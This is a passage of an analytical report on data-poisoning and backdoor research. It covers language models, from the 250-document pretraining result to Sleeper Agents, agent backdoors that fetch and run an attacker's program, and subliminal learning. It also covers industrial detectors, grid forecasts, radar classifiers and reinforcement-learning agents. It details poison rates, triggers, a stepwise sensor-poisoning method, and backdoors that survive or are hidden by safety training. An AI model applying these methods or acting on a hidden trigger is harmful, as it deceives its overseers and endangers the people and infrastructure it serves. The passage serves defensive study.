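Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. This joint study by Anthropic and two British institutes is the source of the 250-document figure in earlier sections. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, so the training data ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest.

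The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The poison taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with dangerous requests shows up only after the model has learned to refuse them. They gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the average token's probability, so a perplexity of 100 means that the average token had a probability of about 1%. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text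 had noticeably broken down.

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, and in those runs perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share more than twenty times smaller.

The results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 poisoned documents raised the perplexity of the 600-million-parameter model by only about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the larger models. The effect also appeared later in that model, about three quarters of the way through training, compared with around halfway for the others. With 500 documents, all four models behaved almost identically.

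The smallest model was the hardest to poison with 250 documents, even though they made up the largest share of its training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the greater dilution in their training data. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, according to Anthropic's charts. The researchers tested no totals between 100 and 250, so although 250 worked, a smaller total may be enough.

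### What changes the number

To test whether the pattern held for another behaviour, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers published its training data and many intermediate versions. They resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

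In a further test, the researchers took Pythia at about a quarter, half and 99% of its original training and trained it on only poisoned text for a few steps. The backdoor took hold after about four batches of 1,024 examples, regardless of how much clean text had come before. That is about 4,000 poisoned examples instead of 250. The researchers think a model has to adjust its parameters to the poison many separate times, so poison is less effective when it arrives all at once. An outsider's pages would normally be spread thinly through a corpus, so this inefficiency offers little protection.

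Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, on data in which some examples taught it to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. They then fitted a curve to the results. With n examples in total, of which p are poisoned,

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

On the curve, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so the attacker needs only about three more examples when there is a hundred times as much data. The researchers warn that other equations would fit their results about as well, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

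They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, mattered more than dataset size. Across the settings they tried, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90, so a developer's routine choices can make a model several times easier or harder to poison.

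The number of poisoned documents an attack needs may also depend on when in training it is measured. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poison changed with both its training progress and its size. There is good evidence that success depends on the number of poisoned documents when the attack makes a model produce gibberish or switch languages, but this evidence doesn't establish one number for every model and behaviour.

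### What clean training does to a backdoor

A backdoor present at the end of pretraining may be gone by the time a customer gets the model. Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

Early in this clean training, the models also stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester would be less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. An attacker whose poison arrives early in pretraining gets this benefit without further effort.

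Clean fine-tuning worked much better. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. The researchers also simulated safety training by showing the poisoned models German questions answered in English. A hundred such examples cut the success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated the backdoor's success in Pythia.

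That last test favoured the defender because the clean examples directly opposed the behaviour that the backdoor produced. Developers can write such examples for faults they expect, such as helping with weapons, but not for faults that nobody has thought of. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, so their 250-document result is evidence about planting a backdoor but does not establish whether it would survive.

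### Earlier evidence on survival

The best-known evidence that backdoors last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family and then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They could also survive adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, this training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they seemed safer than they were. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

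Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, which an attacker who can only edit web pages can't do. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it didn't test whether poisoned web data would create one that durable.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, filled this gap by poisoning the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots through standard post-training. Each poisoned model had one of four planted behaviours:

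| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating private text from its instructions | Yes | Survived, and larger models leaked more |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Survived |

Safety training most directly opposes compliance with harmful requests, so that behaviour's failure to survive is consistent with the simulated safety training on Pythia. The poisoning still had some effect, because the trigger often made Zhang and colleagues' models answer incoherently. They suspect that these models, trained on only about 5% of the full corpus, were too weak to learn the intended pattern.

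Zhang and colleagues also looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which the gibberish survived later training. It clearly survived at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. The 250-document experiment used 420,000 poisoned tokens, which is between these figures, so the two studies roughly agree about gibberish. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their results can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the training data.

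### A preference that faded

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how the effect of poisoning changes as models grow. Graf and colleagues, who studied comment spam as a route into training data, also trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text. The poison was a set of short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and it had no trigger. For each pair of companies, they then used 20 new questions and compared the probabilities each model gave two answers that differed only in the names. A neutral model would favour the company promoted by the poison about half the time.

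At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favored the attacker's company in 71.5% of cases after pretraining, 19.0 percentage points more than an unpoisoned model of the same size. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions and answers, in this case clean ones, reduced the difference to 2.6 points. For the smallest model, it reduced a similar difference of 18.6 points to only 7.4. Larger models generally retained less of the poison's effect.

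For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the amount of poison hardly mattered after instruction tuning. Rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% left differences of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. With only three pairs of companies, differences this small may be partly noise. Before instruction tuning, the lowest rate, about 520,000 tokens of poison, had produced a shift of 11.2 points. The 250 documents contained a similar amount, which suggests that half a million tokens can alter a small base model in more than one way.

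### An agent's backdoor that grew stronger

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a backdoor that became stronger as model size increased. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

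The post-training was clean and had three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on practical tasks. Hu and colleagues compared rare triggers with ordinary-text triggers. A rare trigger is an odd string of characters that the attacker has to get into the agent's input. An ordinary-text trigger is wording that would appear naturally in the target organisation's requests, so the attacker need not deliver anything once the agent is in service.

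They gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and let it try each one 32 times. The table shows the average results after all the post-training:

| Parameters | Ordinary text, any of 32 tries | Ordinary text, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
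| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of requests for which the agent wrote the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries. In a single try, the largest agent did so about half the time with the ordinary-text trigger and less than 2% of the time with the rare one. Hu and colleagues defend the looser measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an office agent that thousands of people use every day, but the single-try figure is more relevant when the attacker gets one chance, for example with a forged message timed for a crisis.

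The two measures also reveal that the rare trigger worked on some requests much better than on others. If each try had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 = 0.44, or 44%

The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have come mostly from a minority of requests. Repeatedly retrying a failed request therefore helps an attacker less than the formula implies.

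Post-training made this backdoor work more often instead of removing it. Immediately after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models wrote the malicious command in 3.8% of single tries with the ordinary-text trigger. The rate rose to 48.7% after fine-tuning on clean examples and stayed about the same through the two later stages. A developer who tested only the base model would therefore have underestimated the danger. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't yet been trained on the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so it can't act on what it has learned.

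Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one point of the unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks. Without the trigger, the finished agents wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries, and agents trained without poison never wrote it.

The results depended heavily on chance, though. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds, and the single-try rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with ordinary text ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%. The average rate clearly rises with model size, but a real attacker gets only one training run and can't choose its seed.

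### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference may arise because clean training only corrects errors that appear on its examples. A preference for Boeing has no trigger and can affect any answer about aircraft, so changes to the model's general way of answering may weaken it. A backdoor is inactive on clean examples, so it causes no errors there for training to correct. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean post-training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger.

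This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted also had no trigger, and they survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of companies from that work and used the same 0.1% rate, yet the effect nearly vanished. They fine-tuned on a different set of instructions, which may explain the difference. Nobody has tested this by putting the same poisoned model through both kinds of post-training.

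The difference in measures also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Graf and colleagues made one comparison per question, so repeated tries could not raise their score. By the single-try measure, the agents' backdoors were also weak in most cases. Only the two larger agents responded strongly, and only to ordinary text. The style of the poison also mattered. When a second style was used at the same rate, the 4-billion-parameter agent's rate of success with ordinary text in at least one of 32 tries fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Its single-try rate was 0.1%.

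Other experiments show no simple effect of model size. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poisoned instruction tuning on models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 49% in an agent with 3 billion parameters and to 40% in one with 7 billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 55% and 44%.

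These results supply some of the evidence missing from Khlaaf and colleagues' claim that attackers could bypass the military's own fine-tuning. Some backdoors from pretraining survive further training, at least in small models. An army that fine-tunes a commercial model on trusted data may weaken a backdoor, but it can't assume the backdoor is gone.

### Comparing the amounts of poison

At 100 million tokens, the 0.1% rate in the agent study involved about 240 times as much poison as the 250 documents. Putting the experiments on a common scale makes it easier to see which results an outsider might plausibly reproduce:

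| Experiment | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 0.00005% | 50,000 | No malicious commands from the 4-billion-parameter agent (ordinary text) |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 420,000 | Gibberish at every size, before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 0.0005% | 500,000 | Malicious command in 0.07% of single tries (rare trigger) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% | 1 million | Gibberish after post-training |
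| Graf and colleagues, 0.1%, largest model | 52 million | Preference shifted by 2.6 points after instruction tuning |
| Hu and colleagues, 0.1%, largest model | 100 million | Malicious command in 50.9% of single tries (ordinary text) or 1.8% (rare trigger) |

The attack in the agent study had very little success at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, a result the abstract highlights. The result comes from one training run of the 4-billion-parameter agent, with the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents. The agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single tries, or about 22 of 32,000. A run with twenty times as much poison had slightly lower rates, 0.8% and 0.04%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. In the comparable run at a 0.1% poisoning rate, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 20.0% of requests.

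In the agent experiments, a poisoning rate of 0.00005% meant 250 documents, and at that rate the agent never wrote the command. This is consistent with the gibberish result for two reasons. The agent documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so the same number of documents held about an eighth as much text. Running an attacker's command is also harder to learn than writing nonsense.

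For this behaviour, the same number of poisoned documents did not work equally well on agents of different sizes. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest agent, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the variation. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to make models produce gibberish was nearly constant across model sizes, but this has not been established for actions.

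Document length also affects how practical comment spam would be. The comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged about 50 tokens. If the total amount of text matters, matching 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, a spammer would have to try to comment on about 6.5 million pages instead of 190,000. Planting 100 million tokens would require trying about 1.5 billion pages, most of a month's crawl.

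Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.1% is nevertheless practical, because an attacker could poison about 0.27% of their corpus through Wikipedia alone. They multiplied Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the corpus by Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% success rate for malicious edits, which assumes that the attacker tries to edit every article. Even poisoning 0.1% would mean trying to edit more than a third of Wikipedia, which its editors would almost certainly notice. A state that runs many websites could publish 100 million tokens much more easily, though a developer who noticed those sites could block them all.

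The evidence that outsiders could plant a simple disruptive backdoor is currently much stronger than the evidence that they could take control of an agent. A backdoor that produces gibberish would still matter to an armed force, since an enemy could use it to disable an analyst's assistant during an attack. But staff would notice the gibberish immediately and could stop using the model.

### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

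The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and never went through realistic post-training. The largest model that did had 7 billion parameters, and the largest agent poisoned during pretraining had 4 billion. The most capable commercial models are far larger, and their developers have not published comparable tests on them.

Souly and colleagues trained models on corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 43. The 11 trillion tokens mentioned in the first section are about 42 times more than their largest corpus. At that size, the 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the training data. The number of poisoned documents needed might stay constant over that range too, but the experiments can't confirm it.

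These experiments also left out a stage that many large developers now add between pretraining and post-training, in which the model sees more high-quality text. Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter agent because they saw no sign of the trend levelling off. But the preference faded in Graf and colleagues' largest models, so some kinds of poison may not follow that trend.

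More subtle behaviours are also largely untested. Hu and colleagues' agents learned to write one fixed command. The researchers did not show that poisoned web data could make a model insert a different weakness into each program it writes, or respond to a trigger that depends on the meaning of a request instead of its wording. A backdoor that made an analyst's assistant misjudge only one country's ships would probably need both abilities. According to Anthropic, earlier researchers found that backdoors in code and backdoors that bypass safety training are harder to plant than those that produce gibberish.

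Zhang and colleagues propose that a developer deliberately put harmless backdoors into a large training run, at several rates, and check which of them still work in the finished product. The results would apply to that developer's own data and post-training, which no outside experiment can reproduce. A defence ministry could ask for the results before buying the model.

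## Whether closed, purpose-collected data can be poisoned too

A utility's sensor logs and an army's radar images never pass through a public web page, so an attacker can't poison them with comment spam or expired domains. But people, instruments and software still produce that data, and an attacker can corrupt any of them. Researchers have tried such attacks on several narrow models of the kind used in infrastructure, mostly with public copies of industrial data. Their success depended heavily on what the attacker could access.

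### One false sensor in a water plant

Many studies of industrial attack detectors use SWaT, a dataset from a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It records 51 sensor readings and device states every second, over seven days of normal running and four days that included 36 attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) used SWaT to test a detector that retrains on the plant's own readings.

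The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of readings and then reconstructs it. A network trained on normal readings reconstructs them well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. The attacker in the experiment had replaced or reprogrammed one water-level sensor. The attacker wanted it to report a low level while the tank was full, without setting off the detector, so that the plant would keep filling the tank until it overflowed.

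The detector learned only from readings that had raised no alarm, so the attacker had to move gradually. The simpler of the two methods worked as follows:

1. Take a normal cycle of readings and the false readings planned for the final attack.
2. Try a sequence partway between the two.
3. If it would raise an alarm, try a smaller step. If not, send it to the plant and let the detector retrain on it.
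4. Repeat from the new position until the detector accepts the planned readings.

This is the same gradual attack as the one on the pump alarm, applied to a model that also learns how several sensors move together. Kravchik and colleagues tested seven attacks, each with four lengths of reading sequence. The simple method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and needed at most 39 poisoned sequences. A more elaborate method, which calculated how each false reading would change the network's parameters, succeeded in 20 of them.

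Each of the 39 sequences covers at least one full cycle of the signal, so the attack is longer than the number suggests. In a separate test on artificial signals, the attacker needed between 12 and 85 poisoned sequences to pass off a false reading that differed from the true one by 90% of the signal's range. The original training data was only as long as ten poisoned sequences, so the attack took up to eight and a half times that much data. An attacker would have to keep this up for a long time, during which operators might notice or the plant's natural drift might undo the work. Kravchik and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule, which they thought reasonable for a state.

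The plant could make the attack much harder by lowering the detector's alarm threshold. At the default threshold of 0.2, an attack that lowered the reported water level by a millimetre a second needed only one or two poisoned sequences. At 0.1, the attack failed with both methods when the detector processed ten or more readings together. The threshold could be lowered to 0.05 without causing any false alarms in the SWaT data.

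*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) concluded that neural attack detectors in physical plants resist poisoning better than malware or image classifiers do. One likely reason is that a false reading has to agree with the readings before and after it and with those of sensors the attacker doesn't control. A file that a stranger uploads to a malware-scanning service doesn't have to agree with other data in this way.

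### Attack records filed as normal

That reassuring result applies to an attacker who controls a sensor. Someone who can write to the plant's stored records has a much easier task, as Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT after adding readings from real attacks, equal to between 1% and 10% of the clean data, to the supposedly normal training data.

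Closed data can be poisoned by accident. A plant stores its readings on a server called a historian, and engineers later export them to train a model. If they mark the wrong hours as the period of an attack, or merge two exports carelessly, attack readings end up among the normal ones. An intruder on the historian could put them there deliberately. At one reading per second, 1% of the training data is about 46 minutes of operation.

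Ozbek and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were real. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives five of the eleven:

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training data | Attacks missed, clean training data | Lowest F1 with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its neighbourhood is | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
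| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to similar training readings | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| Sequence autoencoder | Reconstructs 30 readings at a time | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Principal components | Compares it with a simple linear summary of normal data | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | Counts the random splits needed to separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |

When attack readings chosen at random made up 1% of the training data, the first three detectors had already lost about half their score or more. The two that compare a reading with its neighbours are easy to mislead because the poisoned training data contains readings similar to an attack. Detectors that summarise the whole dataset barely changed, but they missed more attacks before any poisoning. Plant operators who can't trust their archived data may therefore have to accept a detector that misses more attacks.

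The experiment probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so readings taken seconds apart could land in both the training data and the test data. The poison then included near-copies of the attacks that the detector later had to find. An attacker planning a new attack would have to invent plausible readings for it. But the experiment favoured the defender in one respect, because the researchers set each alarm threshold using clean, correctly labelled examples, which a plant with a corrupted archive might not have.

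Random noise did very little harm. When the researchers put slight noise into up to 10% of the normal readings instead of adding attack readings, every detector's score stayed close to the original. They tested only one strength of noise, and coordinated falsification could do more harm. Still, an engineer with limited time to vet a plant's archive would do better to check the labels around known incidents than to look for imprecise gauges.

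### False forecasts for a power grid

Grid operators use forecasts of demand and of solar and wind output to decide how much power to generate, store and buy. The older research on poisoning these forecasts is about crude tampering. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) considers an attacker who inflates a utility's historical demand figures. A model fitted to those figures overestimates future demand, so the utility pays for power it doesn't need. Such tampering affects every forecast, which gives the utility a chance to notice.

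In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that forecast the output of small generators such as solar panels. They used a public dataset with a reading every 15 minutes and simulated four standard test grids with 13 to 123 connection points. The trigger was a small distortion in the readings of the preceding days. When it appeared, the model produced a false forecast for the next day. A backdoor leaves forecasts alone when its trigger is absent.

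Earlier backdoors in forecasting models produced a simple false pattern that the attacker chose in advance, without considering how much it would harm the grid. Chen and colleagues instead looked for the hours when an error would cost the grid most. They then searched the historical data for real days whose weather would have caused expensive errors at those hours. The false forecast looks plausible because it is based on those days.

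When the task was to buy and store power as cheaply as possible, costs averaged 18.5% above the best achievable with the triggered model, compared with 1.3% with a clean model. In a voltage-control task, the share of voltages outside the permitted range rose from 0.12% to 0.80%. Without the trigger, the backdoored model was only slightly less accurate than the clean one.

On one simulated day, the model predicted too much solar power, so the grid's batteries didn't charge enough beforehand. By evening the operator had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt the charging of electric cars. The settings of the main voltage-control equipment didn't change. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator couldn't interrupt the charging, the software found no safe way to run the grid. The damage therefore depended on a control outside the model, which supports the case for limiting what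 a model can decide.

It is less clear who could carry out this attack. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who can't see the model's design or its training. But their method alternates between training the forecasting model and training a second network that designs the trigger, and it gives more weight to poisoned examples the model has not yet learned. Someone who only slips false records into a utility's archive can't control training like this, although the researchers say the attacker could also just upload the poisoned data. The experiment is most convincing as a warning about a company that supplies finished forecasting models. Such companies are plausible targets, since hackers attacked a major American provider of demand forecasts in 2018. That intrusion doesn't show that anyone altered training data.

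Some newer models skip the forecast and propose how to run the grid. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) compared how poisoning affects three ways of building these models and noted that the subject had received little thorough study.

### Target recognition

The road-sign experiment in *BadNets* is a reasonable guide to how a backdoor in a camera-based target recogniser would work. For radar, the trigger would have to change the echo, as a metal reflector does, because ordinary paint would barely affect it. The experiment used photographs, so it doesn't show how reliably a radar model would learn such a trigger.

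Radar datasets are small, so a modest number of false examples can make up a large share of the data. MSTAR, a public benchmark from two American military research agencies, contains radar images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other vehicles. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) used eight of its classes, with 6,626 training images, and reached 99.05% accuracy on the test images. Poisoning 10% of those training images, the rate used in the *BadNets* digit experiments, would take about 660 images, which one dishonest labeller could handle.

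The same work points out that every MSTAR vehicle sits in the centre of its image, surrounded by background clutter, so a model trained on these images may do badly against other backgrounds. The collectors had no hostile purpose, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness by arranging for a particular vehicle to appear in a particular setting.

Hershkovitz warns that poisoned radar or satellite data could make a model miss enemy forces or mistake friendly ones for targets. As an example, he cites a study in which researchers fooled vision models by putting stickers on a stop sign. They didn't alter the training data, so the study is evidence about evasion attacks rather than poisoning. He argues more convincingly that a poisoned classifier used in space could make the same error for months before anyone corrected it, because nobody can visit a satellite or a distant missile site to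 check the model's output.

### An agent trained in a tampered simulator

Some models learn from a simulator instead of a stored dataset, so whoever controls the simulator controls the training data. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) at Boston University and the research institute SRI International planted backdoors in agents that played six Atari video games.

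The researchers changed 20,000 of the 80 million game states seen in training, or 0.025%, by adding a three-by-three-pixel patch to a corner of the screen. When the patch was present, the agent received the highest reward for an action the attacker had chosen and the lowest reward for any other. In one version, the attacker also changed the agent's actions during training, as a dishonest training company could. In the other, the attacker changed only the screen and the reward, as the author of a tampered simulator could.

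Both versions worked. With the patch on the screen, the agents took the chosen action 99% to 100% of the time. In the game Breakout, the poisoned agents with the patch lost a life after about 25 states on average, while a normal agent lasted 723. Without the patch, the poisoned agents played as well as the normal one.

The poisoned share was only 0.025% because the training run was so long, but it amounted to 20,000 examples, 80 times the 250 documents in the language-model experiment. The attacker also kept the patch on the screen without a break until the agent failed, which would be harder against a moving vehicle. Atari agents choose from a short list of actions, whereas a drone adjusts its speed and heading continuously. Kiourti and colleagues thought a backdoor would probably work with continuous control too but did not test it. The experiment is still relevant to a military that buys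 its simulators or training from a contractor, because it involved no web data and the attack needed no access to the finished agent.

### Insiders and labellers

An employee with access to the training data can add a few poisoned examples without breaking into anything. Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders who act out of grievance, and tend to cause conspicuous damage, from insiders recruited by a foreign intelligence service or a competitor. Recruited insiders pose a greater risk of planting a backdoor, because they have a reason to keep it small and leave it in place for years.

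An insider can also poison data after reviewers have approved it, by changing the scripts that prepare it for training. These scripts normally resize images, fill gaps in sensor logs and make altered copies of examples to enlarge the dataset. A developer can guard against such tampering by computing a hash of the dataset after all the processing and checking those final files instead of the originals.

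Labelling usually involves more people with less supervision. Hershkovitz cites a study in which 25% to 35% of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked suspicious or unreliable. Most of those workers were probably careless rather than hostile. He infers that a coordinated 3% to 5% of labellers could systematically change a model, which is plausible, but the study did not measure this.

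The usual protection is to have several people label each image and take the majority answer. Suppose 5% of labellers are dishonest and agree on the false label they want. If one person labels each of the 6,626 radar images, about 330 get the false label. If three people label each image, at least two of them have to be dishonest, and the probability is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.0073

That leaves about 48 false labels. The calculation assumes that the developer assigns images at random. If labellers can choose their own tasks, as Hershkovitz notes malicious workers do, three accomplices can all pick the images they want to mislabel and outvote the other labellers. Random assignment adds almost no expense and removes most of that advantage.

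Hospitals and allied armies sometimes want to train a model together without showing each other their data. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own records and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. This keeps the records private, but it also prevents the organiser from inspecting them. One dishonest participant can poison the shared model even if everyone else's data is clean.

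### Suppliers and borrowed models

Equipment makers could poison the data even earlier than insiders could. Kravchik and colleagues warn that spare sensors protect a plant against breakdowns but not against a deliberate attack, because the spares usually sit in the same place and come from the same supplier. Three gauges from one factory may all give the same false reading, so an engineer who compares them may not notice the error. Gauges from different makers, connected by separate cables, would give a more independent check.

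A closed dataset is also often used only in the last stage of a model's training. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public foundation models, and that infrastructure operators reuse open-source vision models. A poisoned model of this kind could affect energy, transport and manufacturing at once. The Swedish road-sign experiment and the later work on language models both indicate that a backdoor can partly survive retraining on clean data. A buyer who asks only where the fine-tuning data came from would therefore miss most of the model's training.

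### Sensors that an opponent can deceive

Military sensors record what an opponent chooses to do in front of them. An army that knows a rival's satellites are photographing an exercise can decide which vehicles to leave in the open and what to attach to them. Suppose it puts a distinctive reflector on every missile launcher for two years. The rival collects the images itself, its analysts label them correctly, and its model learns to associate launchers with reflectors. If the army then removes the reflectors in a war, the model may miss launchers.

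This example is invented, and the attack would not work against developers who also had plenty of images of launchers without reflectors. But it shows why a complete record of where data came from can't guarantee that the data is sound, since every image has a known source, an honest collector and a true label.

The developer can reduce the risk by collecting images in several places and seasons, including at times the opponent doesn't expect. But when equipment rarely appears, the opponent may control nearly every example of it.

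### Data that another model wrote

When real examples are scarce, developers often use one model to produce training data for another. A language model can write practice questions and answers, and a vision model can label images faster than people can. The generated data never appears on the web, so it would pass a rule that bans scraped pages, but its quality still depends on the model that produced it. If a labelling model has a backdoor, it gives the attacker's label to any image that contains the trigger, and the new model learns the same fault from data its developer regards as private.

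A reviewer may not be able to catch this by reading the generated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any output that didn't fit the required format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, although its training data contained nothing about animals. They got similar results using a teacher that earlier fine-tuning had made malicious.

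The effect appeared when the teacher and the student started from the same base model, and generally did not appear when they started from different ones. The mathematics suggests that the shared starting parameters explain this. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, tends to move the student's parameters in the direction the teacher's moved when it acquired its trait, so the student acquires the trait too. If the student starts with different parameters, there is no reason to expect them to move in that direction.

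Given this condition, a fairly simple precaution is to generate data with a model from a different family than the one being trained. The provenance record for a generated example should also name the model that wrote it. The experiments passed on general preferences and dispositions, so they don't establish that a precise backdoor with a hidden trigger would also pass through unrelated numbers.

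### Why one bad example matters more in a small dataset

Closed datasets are usually much smaller than web corpora, and in a model that averages its data, each example has more influence when the dataset is smaller. For example, the pump alarm fires at three standard deviations above the mean, so adding one reading of 60 to 1,000 clean readings raises its threshold from 56 to about 56.1. Adding the same reading to only 100 clean readings raises the threshold to about 56.8, roughly ten times the increase.

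The effect is strongest for rare categories. If a target-recognition dataset has 2,000 images of a common truck and 20 of a new missile launcher, ten false labels would corrupt 0.5% of the truck examples but half of the launcher examples, and the launcher may be the vehicle the army most needs to recognise.

Large neural networks follow the averaging rule less closely. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed with the size of the dataset, so a small dataset gives an attacker who poisons fine-tuning data this way only a slight advantage.

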